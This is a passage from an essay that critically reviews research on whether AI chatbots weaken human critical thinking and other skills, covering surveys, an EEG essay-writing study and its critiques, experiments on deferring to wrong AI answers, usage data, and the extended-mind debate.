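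It is also unclear how strong the link is, because the paper contains two sets of correlations:

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| AI use and critical thinking | −0.49 | −0.68 |
| AI use and offloading | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Offloading and critical thinking | −0.48 | −0.75 |

AI use would account for about 24% of the differences in critical thinking according to the first set and about 46% according to the second. Gerlich does not explain the discrepancy. In the text, −0.494 is the correlation with a single item, how often people evaluate their sources, so the first set may not use the full scale.

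Gerlich also concludes that offloading explains much of the link. He used a mediation analysis, which divides a link between two things into a part that runs through a third and a part that does not:

total effect (−0.42) = effect through offloading (−0.25) + remaining effect (−0.17)

By this calculation, offloading accounts for about 60% of the link. That is consistent with AI use leading to offloading, which then weakens critical thinking, but the calculation gives a similar result when the order is reversed. With the second set of correlations, offloading accounts for about 57% of the link if AI use comes first, and about 53% if poor critical thinking comes first and leads people to offload and therefore to use AI. Gerlich questioned everyone only once, so his data can't show which order is right.

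The youngest participants, aged 17 to 25, used AI most and had the lowest critical-thinking scores, while those aged 46 and over used it least and scored highest. A survey from before chatbots might have found the same gap in scores, though it is often taken as a warning about a generation growing up with AI. The young participants also had less education and experience. Almost half of the whole sample had a doctorate, which hardly anyone has at 20, and more educated people both used AI less and rated their thinking more highly. Gerlich's main regression includes education but does not list age.

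The numbers have other problems. Gerlich (2025), in *Correction*, replaced a table that had duplicated another and wrote that the conclusions were unaffected. But the table he cites as showing that critical thinking varies with AI use has no row for AI use. Its figures for education also still match those in the corrected table, although the two tables are supposed to describe different outcomes. His best-fitting statistical model explained 37% of the variation in critical thinking among the people it was fitted to, but only about 12% among people left out of the fitting.

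Gerlich also interviewed 50 of the participants, and several worried that they were losing the ability to think for themselves. These worries deserve attention, but they don't show that the participants' thinking had declined. The survey is reasonable evidence that heavy users of digital tools see themselves as less critical, but very weak evidence that the tools made them less critical.

### Less effort at work and in coursework

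For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers how they used AI in their jobs. The workers gave 936 examples and said how much critical thinking and effort each had involved. Those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more.

Lee and colleagues surveyed workers about their effort while using AI, and reduced effort is often the reason for using it. A project manager who has an AI assistant write a routine reminder should think less about it than if she wrote it herself. The survey did not test whether the workers could still think critically about other things, or about the same task without AI. The workers also had to estimate how much effort the task would have taken without AI, which is hard if they no longer do it by hand.

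In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) looked for a broader change. They distinguished a student who uses AI to get past one hard problem from one who, after months of routine use, becomes unwilling to think hard about any of her coursework. The second student's thinking disposition would have changed, and this is the kind of harm most likely to spread to tasks she doesn't hand over.

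A survey of 299 science, technology, engineering and mathematics students at five North American universities covered three habits: reflecting on one's own understanding, wanting to know why something works, and critical thinking, which included both openness to other views and scepticism about evidence. Students who trusted AI and routinely used it reported weaker habits. More experience with AI, or more years at university, did not seem to protect them. Students who were keen on technology, comfortable with risk and confident with computers were more likely to report weak habits, which the researchers had not expected.

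The scales are better than Gerlich's because they come from questionnaires that other researchers had already checked. But they are still self-ratings, and the students answered them only once. Choudhuri and colleagues assumed in their model that trust leads to routine use and that routine use weakens the habits. But they describe one of those habits, the need for understanding, as "a stable difference in what feels intellectually satisfying", which suggests that the cause runs the other way. If the need is stable, a few months of chatbot use should not change it much, and students who never cared why a method worked would have more reason to let AI do the problem.

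The students were also describing their coursework, much of which they may have been doing with AI. A student who accurately reports reflecting less on her assignments might still reflect as much as before on a friend's advice. *ChatGPT produces more "lazy" thinkers* (2025), another study that relied entirely on self-reports, acknowledges that people may misjudge how deeply they are thinking and suggests adding behavioural measures or brain recordings.

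### Brain activity while writing essays

In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, the best-known study of AI and thinking, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays in three sessions over four months. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used no tools. Eighteen of the participants returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used ChatGPT wrote without tools and those who had written without tools used ChatGPT.

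Everyone wore an electroencephalography (EEG) cap, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The researchers measured connectivity, which is how strongly the signals at different electrodes are statistically related. They report that connectivity was strongest in people who wrote without tools, weaker in those who used a search engine and weakest in those who used ChatGPT. People who had used ChatGPT also felt less ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them a few minutes later.

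Lower connectivity during a task does not mean the brain has become less capable. A passenger's brain probably does less of the work of driving than the driver's, but the passenger may drive just as well. Lower activity can be a good sign, as in the experiment where saving information seemed to lighten people's mental load. It would be surprising if people's brains had been equally busy when ChatGPT was writing much of the text.

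Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, add that differences in connectivity could come from shifts of attention, a change of strategy or lower motivation. They also criticize how the researchers counted connections. A connection counted as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another, so the number of such connections doesn't show how strong a group's connectivity was overall. If every connection were slightly but reliably stronger in one group, that group would have all the significant connections, even though the two groups' brains were almost equally connected.

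The pattern was also less neat than the summary suggests. Stanković and colleagues note that the ChatGPT group had stronger connectivity than the search-engine group in some frequency bands. In one band, the ChatGPT group seems to have had a larger number of significant connections than even the people who wrote without tools.

The researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data. Even if the groups did not differ, 1,000 tests at the usual threshold would give about 50 significant results by chance. The researchers say they corrected for this, but Stanković and colleagues could not tell from the paper how strictly. Stanković and colleagues also calculate that the study needed about 159 people for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Even the more usual 80% chance would require roughly 100 people, almost twice as many as took part.

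The difficulty with quoting was one of the clearer results, but it has a simple explanation. People, like the programming students, remember less of what they did not write themselves. People who used a search engine could quote about as well as those with no tools. This fits poorly with the researchers' idea of a "cognitive debt" that grows with the amount of help, though people using a search engine also write their own sentences.

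### The session in which people switched

The fourth session is the most relevant to whether AI use does lasting harm, because only then did people who had used ChatGPT have to write without it. They had weaker brain connectivity in two frequency bands, which Kosmyna and colleagues interpret as under-engagement. *PAUSE* describes this as a lingering effect.

The 18 participants were split between two directions of switching, so one or two unusual people could have changed the result. The ChatGPT users were also writing without help for the first time in the study, while their natural comparison group had already done so three times. The ChatGPT users may just have needed to adjust, like the route planners who had practised with a pen and then had to work without one. They were returning to topics they had written about before, which may have taken less effort the second time.

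Stanković and colleagues suggest adding a comparison group that writes about a familiar topic with the same tool as before. If people who had written alone throughout also had weaker connectivity when they returned to an old topic, familiarity would explain at least part of the result. They also found that the paper contradicts itself about how well people could quote their essays in this session. In one place, people who had switched from ChatGPT to writing alone did better than people who had switched the other way, and in another they did worse.

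Kosmyna and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply to these criticisms, but they have been fairly cautious outside the paper. On the website for *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, they call the conclusions preliminary, list the small sample from a few neighbouring universities as a limitation, and say the results may not apply to tasks other than essays. Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025), in *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, answer "No!" to the question of whether chatbots make people "dumber" and ask journalists not to write about "brain rot" or "damage". That caution is hard to reconcile with the paper's subtitle, which describes an "accumulation of cognitive debt". The study shows that people were less involved in writing when ChatGPT helped, but it shows very little about what they could do afterwards.

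### Accepting wrong answers

Unlike the surveys, some experiments test how critically people think about what AI tells them. In 2026, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave reported three experiments with 1,372 people on what they call "cognitive surrender". They used puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

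Participants solving puzzles could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers secretly controlled whether it gave the right answer. In the first experiment, compared with a group without AI, participants' accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Those who consulted it when it was wrong followed its answer about four times in five. People who more often rejected its wrong answers tended to trust AI less, enjoy thinking more and have higher fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Participants still followed some wrong answers when they were paid for correct ones and told how they were doing.

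Bengio and colleagues describe a similar result from a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a mistake if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

These experiments are better evidence than the surveys because they score people's answers rather than asking people to judge their own thinking. But they measure only how much people defer to the tool while they have it. Someone who accepts a chatbot's wrong answer of 10 cents might have reached the correct answer of 5 cents on her own. Some people must have been able to, because otherwise the wrong advice would not have lowered the scores. Shaw and Nave's comparison therefore shows people failing to use an ability they still had, but it can't show whether a year of accepting answers would weaken that ability.

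Deferring to an assistant is not always a failure of critical thinking. If the assistant is nearly always right about a certain kind of question, checking every answer may waste time. But people may be no more careful when it is wrong.

### Other explanations for the link

Leaving aside the problems with self-ratings, there are at least four ways to explain why heavy users of AI report less critical thinking. They predict different results for studies that test people without AI:

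| Explanation | Heavy users' scores on an unaided test now | The same people a year later |
|---|---|---|
| AI use weakens critical thinking | Lower | They fall further behind light users |
| Weaker thinkers use AI more | Lower, and already lower before they used AI | The gap stays about the same |
| Busy people use AI more and have less time to think | No lower, if everyone has time and is rested | Everyday habits change with workload, not with AI use |
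| People make less effort with AI but keep the ability | No lower, if they have a reason to try | Scores hold up, though effort with AI stays low |

The surveys are consistent with all four explanations. Gerlich, Lee and Choudhuri surveyed each participant only once and did not test how anyone performed without AI.

Some evidence supports the idea that weaker thinkers use AI more, much as poor navigators may rely more on GPS. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who enjoyed thinking and reasoned well deferred to the assistant less. They presumably had these traits before they used the assistant, so differences in how people treat AI need not result from using it.

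The fourth explanation fits Lee's results and the EEG recordings, which both concern effort during a task. It also fits the supervised placement tests in mathematics, where students did not rush once they could no longer copy answers. Cash and colleagues argue that basic abilities resist change, but this is less reassuring for critical thinking than for working memory, because critical thinking is at least partly learned.

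These explanations can also be true together, or one after another. A manager may start using an assistant because she is busy, get used to accepting its answers, and after some years find it harder to spot a bad argument. In the first few months, only her effort would have changed. The randomized experiments on persistence are stronger evidence that AI itself can reduce effort, but only in the short term.

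### Following the same people over time

Bengio and colleagues write that relying on AI "may negatively impact" critical thinking and memory, but they call the research "nascent" and say it needs further support. They also warn policymakers that it is hard to distinguish a short-term adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change.

Their summary relies heavily on two studies, Gerlich's survey and the study of Polish endoscopists. It reports that the doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI fell by 6%. This understates the fall, which was 6 percentage points, or about 21% of the original rate. But the doctors had partly handed this skill over to AI, so its decline is weak evidence about critical thinking in general.

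Few studies have tested the same people before and after a long period of AI use. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found little longitudinal research, and in September *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still described the long-term evidence as limited. It adds that the EEG study does not establish lasting damage to the brain.

*Evolution of University Students' AI Dependency and Creativity* (Yin, Jin and Yang, 2026) seems at first to fill the gap. It reports 788 responses from surveys of students at a university in eastern China in January, April, October and December 2025. Students in the three later surveys rated their creativity when working with AI 0.6 to 0.95 standard deviations lower than students in January had, which is a large fall for less than a year.

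However, the researchers acknowledge that they can't say whether anyone's creativity changed, because they questioned different students each time. The first survey had only 124 students and none from the sciences, although the fall remained when the researchers compared humanities students alone. The surveys also asked students about their creativity when using AI, not without it. In interviews, students said they had become disappointed with AI's unreliable answers. A student who expected brilliant ideas from a chatbot in January and had seen its mistakes by December might give a lower rating even if she was as creative as ever. The fall in creativity came without a reliable change in students' dependence on AI over the same months.

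## Do general assistants displace more abilities than earlier tools did?

Few studies have followed people through years of AI use, so the claim that assistants do broader harm than earlier tools rests largely on the wider range of tasks they can do. A calculator only does sums, but an assistant can write a project manager's emails, compare two suppliers and suggest what to say in a difficult meeting. If people lose abilities they stop using, a tool that can do more of their thinking could lead them to lose more abilities.

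### Part of a task or most of it

The philosopher Heersmink (2024), in *Use of large language models might affect our cognitive skills*, warns that chatbots could weaken people's writing and thinking because they can produce sophisticated text or code from very little input. He distinguishes between giving a tool a small, routine part of a mental task and giving it most or all of the task. Kelly and Burkell use the calculator as an example of the first and the navigation system as an example of the second.

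People can use an assistant in either way. The manager can have it correct the spelling in a report she wrote, or have it write the whole report and then check it for mistakes. Even a calculator does the whole task if she only wants to know 15% of 80. So the distinction applies more to ways of using a tool than to tools themselves.

In typical use, the four tools compare roughly as follows:

| Tool | Mental steps it can take over | Steps it leaves to the user | Activities it is useful for |
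|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Computation | Choosing the calculation, judging whether the answer is plausible | A few, all involving numbers |
| Navigation system | Planning a route, keeping track of position, deciding where to turn | Choosing the destination, driving, watching the traffic | One, travel |
| Search engine | Finding pages that may contain an answer | Wording the query, choosing, comparing and combining sources | Many, wherever people look things up |
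| Assistant | Finding, summarizing and analysing information, suggesting ideas, writing, recommending a decision | Saying what is wanted, judging the result, deciding whether to use it | Most work with words, numbers or code |

An AI assistant is unusual because it can do most of a task in a very wide range of activities. A search engine is also a very broad tool, since people can look up almost anything, but it does only a small part of each task. People still have to choose sources, read several of them, interpret them and put them together, as Wharton's *Are We Being Deskilled by AI?* points out. A navigation system does most of a task, but only when people travel.

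The last two rows have started to overlap. Google now shows an AI-written summary above the links for many searches, so someone who thinks she is using a search engine may also be handing over the comparing and combining.

### Analysis, synthesis and new ideas

Kelly and Burkell think the important difference is the kind of thinking that assistants can take over. They use Bloom's taxonomy, a 1956 ranking of educational goals that puts recall at the bottom and analysis, synthesis and evaluation at the top. A pupil who relies on a calculator may lose some practice near the bottom but gains time for harder problems, which seems a reasonable trade. Relying on navigation tools does more harm because finding the way involves planning and decisions. Kelly and Burkell argue that assistants are the first of these tools to take over analysis, synthesis and the generation of ideas, which are among the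 main things schools try to teach.

Kelly and Burkell's clearest example is essay writing. They argue that writing is a way of thinking as well as recording thoughts. Once a sentence is on the page, the writer can reread it, move it, compare it with another or delete it, and this often leads to ideas she would not have had otherwise. According to Kelly and Burkell, a student who gives a chatbot her own rough ideas and then edits its draft skips much of the same thinking as a student who asks for the whole essay, even though she may feel that the essay is still hers.

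They also worry about uses that many schools allow, such as asking for essay topics or an explanation of a difficult concept. These uses are more common than outright cheating. They cite a 2025 survey of British undergraduates in which 58% used AI to explain concepts, up from 36% a year earlier, and 18% put AI-generated text into their assignments after editing it. Someone who reads an explanation from a chatbot does not have to find the main point of a long text or reconcile two sources that disagree.

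But a good textbook also reconciles sources for its readers, and teachers don't usually think textbooks stop pupils from learning to analyse. A textbook, though, covers a fixed set of topics and can't do the exercises at the end of the chapter. An assistant can explain the concept, answer the questions about it and write the essay meant to test whether the student understood it.

Kelly and Burkell mostly identify the skills a task requires without AI, then infer that people who hand it over could fail to learn them. This is plausible, but they don't measure any loss. They cite Gerlich's survey and the EEG study of essay writers, though neither provides much evidence about what people can do unaided. They also point out that people who brainstorm with AI produce more similar ideas. That could be because these people rely on the same suggestions, not because they have become less creative.

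Margondai and colleagues similarly argue that earlier tools took over storage and calculation but left people to compose their own thoughts. They describe this as a hypothesis with "early, methodologically limited support". *The calculator analogy* (2026) compares chatbots with calculators in education and predicts that assistants will have similar kinds of effects to earlier technologies, with greater opportunities and more serious risks. It cites four meta-analyses from 2025 in which students who used chatbots tended to do better, including on measures of higher-order reasoning. So using a tool that can do analysis may also help people learn to analyse.

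### What people use chatbots for

An assistant can displace only the abilities that people stop using. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers a sample of messages from individual ChatGPT accounts between July 2024 and September 2026. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 28.1% of requests in the latest figures were for practical advice. Writing had previously been the largest category. Coding help had fallen to 4.6%. *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that about one message in five sought information, and OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* puts images and other media at 7.8%.

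Work's share of ChatGPT requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2%, and the leading work use in the United States was help with decisions (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). But the data leave out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers, so they understate how much people use AI for work and for code.

Independent data also show a wide spread of subjects. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* collected a year of ChatGPT conversations from volunteers in the United States and sorted the conversations, about 3.4 million in total, into 28 subjects. The largest, health, accounted for only about one conversation in ten.

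Millions of people can collectively use chatbots for many kinds of work even if each person hands over only a few. One person may use a chatbot only for recipes and another only for spreadsheets. However, OpenAI reports in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) that people use ChatGPT for a broader range of tasks over time. This is some evidence that individual users are handing over more kinds of work, but it doesn't show how much of each task they still do themselves.

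OpenAI's distinction between "asking" and "doing" is more helpful here. Asking means seeking information or clarification, and doing means wanting ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task. Work messages are more than twice as likely as other messages to be requests to do something. Outside work, asking is more common. If the manager has the assistant write a project plan, she loses the practice of writing one, but if she asks it why her tomato plants are turning yellow, she may lose nothing, because she would otherwise have looked it up or asked a neighbour.

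Messages also can't show whether a request replaced mental work or added to it. *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?* (Pillay, 2026) describes an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 responses from AI users. Students, teachers and academics were especially likely to report both that AI helped them learn and that they worried about losing mental abilities. Tradespeople also often reported learning, but hardly any reported that worry. One possible reason is that an electrician who uses a chatbot to understand a contract is taking on something new, while a student who uses one to summarize a chapter is often skipping work she was supposed to do. Because these are self-reports, they can't confirm that either group gained or lost a skill.

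### Chatbots compared with web search

For many people, a chatbot replaces a search engine. In a Pew survey, most people in the United States who use AI said they use it for searches, while less than a quarter use it to make images (Hutchinson, 2026, *ChatGPT is the most popular AI tool for people in the US*).

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared large language models with web search in seven experiments with 10,462 participants in total. In their abstract, reprinted in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), they propose that people learn less deeply from AI summaries because they no longer have to find and combine sources themselves.

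*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the main experiments. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. Some used Google to learn how to plant one and others used ChatGPT, and then they all wrote their advice.

Those two groups may have read different facts, so the second experiment held the facts constant. Each of the 1,979 participants could type only one query. Whatever they typed, they got the same prepared information, either as linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. The third experiment kept the platform constant by comparing Google's ordinary links with its AI Overview, this time for advice on leading a healthier life.

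People who learned from summaries spent less time learning and reported shallower knowledge, even when the facts were identical. They also put less thought into their advice and felt less ownership of it. Their advice tended to be shorter, refer to facts less often and more closely resemble what other people wrote. In another experiment, 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing how its writers had learned about the topic. Price (2025) reports in *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article* that the raters found the advice from chatbot users less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

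Adding links to the summaries did not remove the difference. In an experiment with about 800 people, only about one person in four clicked on any of the web links in ChatGPT's answers, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*. People could have compared the sources themselves, but most had no reason to once they had an answer.

The results agree with those of an earlier, smaller study, *Cognitive ease at a cost* (Stadler, Bannert and Sailer, 2024). In that study, students who researched a scientific question with a chatbot found it less demanding than those who used a search engine, but went into less depth.

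Melumad and Yun's experiments are good evidence that people do less of the work when they learn from a summary, but weaker evidence about how much they know afterwards. Participants rated their own learning, and they were paid the same however good their advice was, so brief advice may reflect low effort as well as shallow knowledge. They could also stop whenever they liked, and people may learn less from chatbots partly because they stop sooner. At Middlebury College, where sessions had a fixed length, students with ChatGPT did better on a test of what they had learned, though some of that gain came from cheating.

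The experiments also didn't test whether people became worse at using sources. That would require having both groups use one tool or the other for weeks, then asking them to research a new topic from conflicting web pages without AI. Someone who learned little about vegetable gardens from a summary might still be able to research beekeeping.

People can use AI assistants and search engines together. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* (2026) describes students using AI to clarify a problem or suggest search terms, then checking the facts with a search engine. These students still compare sources themselves, but they hand over some of the initial work.

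### Why breadth might matter

Assistants can do more kinds of work than earlier tools, and people use them for many kinds. They may therefore erode more abilities, but this is an inference. No known study has compared the long-term effects of an assistant with those of a narrow tool, and researchers interviewed for The Standard's *Generative AIs power sparks fears of dumbing humans down* agreed that large, long-term studies are still lacking.

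A simple model can show how the inference might work. Many activities share a mental step, such as putting points in a sensible order. The amount of practice someone gets at that step each week is

weekly practice = sum over all activities of (hours × share of the work that uses the step × fraction not delegated).

Suppose the manager spends two hours a week on each of five activities: emails, reports, presentations, project plans and meeting summaries. She spends half of that time deciding what order to put her points in. If she does everything herself, she gets 5 × 2 × 0.5 = 5 hours of practice at ordering points each week. These numbers are invented. The table shows how her hours of practice change if she delegates some of the work.

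| | Hours of work handed over | Hours of practice left |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0 | 5 |
| A narrow tool writes all her emails | 2 | 4 |
| An assistant does 60% of all five activities | 6 | 2 |
| The same, but she spends 3 of the 6 freed hours on equally demanding work | 6 | 3.5 |

She still practises ordering points in the other four activities when she uses the narrow tool, but the assistant reduces her practice in all of them, and her total practice falls by more than half.

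This comparison is a little unfair, because the assistant takes over three times as much work. If it did only 20% of each activity, it would save the manager the same two hours as the email tool and leave her the same four hours of practice. In this model, breadth does harm only by letting people hand over more work. A tool that only writes emails can never take away more than one hour of this practice a week, but an assistant could take away nearly all of it.

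The practice a writer loses also depends on which part of the work she delegates. If she orders the points herself and the assistant turns her outline into sentences, she may save up to half of her time and lose no practice at ordering them. If she asks for an outline and writes the sentences herself, she may save just as much time but lose nearly all of that practice. Surveys often ask about hours of AI use, which would not distinguish between these cases.

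An experiment could test the effect of breadth by giving two groups the same total amount of help. One group would hand over all of one activity, and the other would hand over a fifth of each of five activities. If the model is right, both groups should do about equally well on a later test of ordering points, and a third group that handed over much more than a fifth of each of the five should do worse.

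### Some abilities may not need the practice

The model does not predict what happens to a skill when practice falls from five hours a week to two. If two hours is enough to maintain the manager's skill, it does not decline. If the shared step is holding several things in mind, she also practices it often in other activities, and Cash and colleagues expect such basic abilities to be hard to change.

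Sam Gilbert, a psychologist who studies reminders, is sceptical for a related reason. He told Pillay that tools change people's incentive to use an ability without necessarily changing their capacity to use it. People with maps have less reason to memorize routes, but they still could. He adds that people made similar predictions about Google and television, so anyone who expects a different outcome this time needs "a really good argument". Margondai and colleagues note that Plato objected to writing on similar grounds, and that few people now think literacy made anyone less intelligent.

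This objection is convincing for basic abilities such as working memory, but less so for learned skills such as weighing evidence or organizing an argument. Kelly and Burkell cite research in which practice was key to acquiring critical thinking. Practice may matter less for keeping it, so there may be less reason to worry about an experienced manager than about a graduate who has always had an assistant.

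Under Gilbert's distinction, people can also be worse off without losing any capacity. If the manager could still analyse a supplier's offer but never does, she makes some decisions without thinking them through.

### Is directing an assistant also practice?

To use an assistant well, people have to say clearly what they want, notice what is missing and judge whether the answer is right. Divekar, Guerra and Gonzalez (2025) argue that when students learn with chatbots, their effort moves from finding and combining sources to recognizing and stating the gaps in their own knowledge. That skill is also useful, and students probably practice it less with a search engine.

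In the model, this would reduce the loss. If the manager spent two of her six freed hours carefully checking whether the assistant had put its points in the right order, and half of that work used the same skill, she would get three hours of practice instead of two.

The philosopher Andy Clark told Pillay that cooperating with AI differs from delegating to it. At best, a person's prompts improve the AI's answers, which improve her next prompts. The programmers who did best on the Trio quiz worked a little like this, questioning the assistant about the code it had written.

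But many people don't check much, as Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments showed. Checking also requires knowledge that people usually get by doing the work. Zana Buçinca, who studies how people work with AI, told Pillay that companies assume experts will supervise these systems while removing the practice that makes people experts. Again, the problem is more serious for the graduate than for the manager.

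The effect may depend on when people start using the assistant. Pillay describes a study by researchers in Chicago and Toronto in which people analysed documents and wrote an argument. When they had enough time, those who used AI from the beginning did worse, partly because they settled too soon on its framing of the problem. Those who used it after thinking the problem through considered opposing views more deeply. So directing an assistant can be good practice, but whether it makes up for the practice people lose depends on habits that the tool doesn't require.

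### What people do with the time they save

Pupils with calculators did not get worse at solving problems, perhaps because they had more time to practise. The manager could likewise spend her freed hours on negotiations or on a harder analysis she never had time for. In the model, three hours of equally demanding work raise her practice from 2 hours to 3.5. She would need four such hours to match someone with the narrow email tool, and all six to return to her original level.

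She might also become better at other things. If she spends the time talking to clients, she may get less practice at ordering points on paper and more at noticing when someone is unhappy. The model includes only one skill, so it would show a loss even if she were better at her job.

However, pupils with calculators had an obvious harder task to move on to, which the calculator couldn't do. An assistant can often do the harder task too. If it summarizes five reports so that the manager has more time to decide between suppliers, she can also ask it which supplier to choose. Because assistants can do so many kinds of task, they make it easier to save time, but it is less certain that people will spend that time on demanding work.

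People may also stop earlier, as Barcaui's students did when they prepared presentations with ChatGPT. Those students may have used the extra time for something just as valuable, but they did not use it to learn the material. The effect on shared skills depends heavily on what people do with the time that assistants save and how demanding those activities are, but nobody seems to have measured this in detail.

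### Counting the person and the tool together

In his better-known argument, Clark challenges the idea that offloading is a loss. In 1998, he and David Chalmers proposed that the mind can extend beyond the head. In their example, a man called Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes addresses in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address as automatically as someone else would remember it. They argued that this makes the notebook part of Otto's memory.

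On this view, testing people without their tools is a little like testing Otto without his notebook. Transformer's *No, ChatGPT isn't 'making us stupid'* uses Clark's ideas to argue that relying on Google Maps is not inherently wrong, and quotes his claim that the brain is "unconcerned about where and how things get done". If the manager and her assistant together write better reports than she used to alone, the combined system has improved.

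An assistant probably doesn't meet the original conditions for being part of its user's mind, which according to Margondai and colleagues included being reliably available, easy to access and automatically trusted. Otto trusts his notebook without checking the entries because he wrote them himself. But an assistant's answers can be wrong in ways its user did not cause, so she should not trust them automatically. Margondai and colleagues conclude that someone who uses an assistant well consults it as she might consult a colleague, and that it isn't part of her mind in the classical sense. They prefer José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold's term "AI extenders", which doesn't require automatic trust and allows that the extended ability may wither. Clark is more open to comparing AI with the extended mind. In a 2025 paper, he and two other philosophers argued that language models connected to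 a store of documents work in ways that resemble it. He also told Pillay that AI is "not quite a person, but it certainly isn't a notebook".

Even if the assistant counts as part of the manager's mind, her unaided performance can fall. Proponents of the extended-mind view dispute how much that matters. It matters little for tasks she will always do with the assistant, just as few people need to work out square roots by hand. It matters more when she has to answer at once in a meeting, or when the assistant gives a confident but wrong answer.

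If using the assistant for emails and reports made the manager worse at organizing an argument, she would also contribute less to their joint work and might not notice when it wrote a report with the points in the wrong order. Clark thinks people need to get better at judging what they and their tools can each do. An assistant can help the manager with that, but she still has to decide when to believe it.
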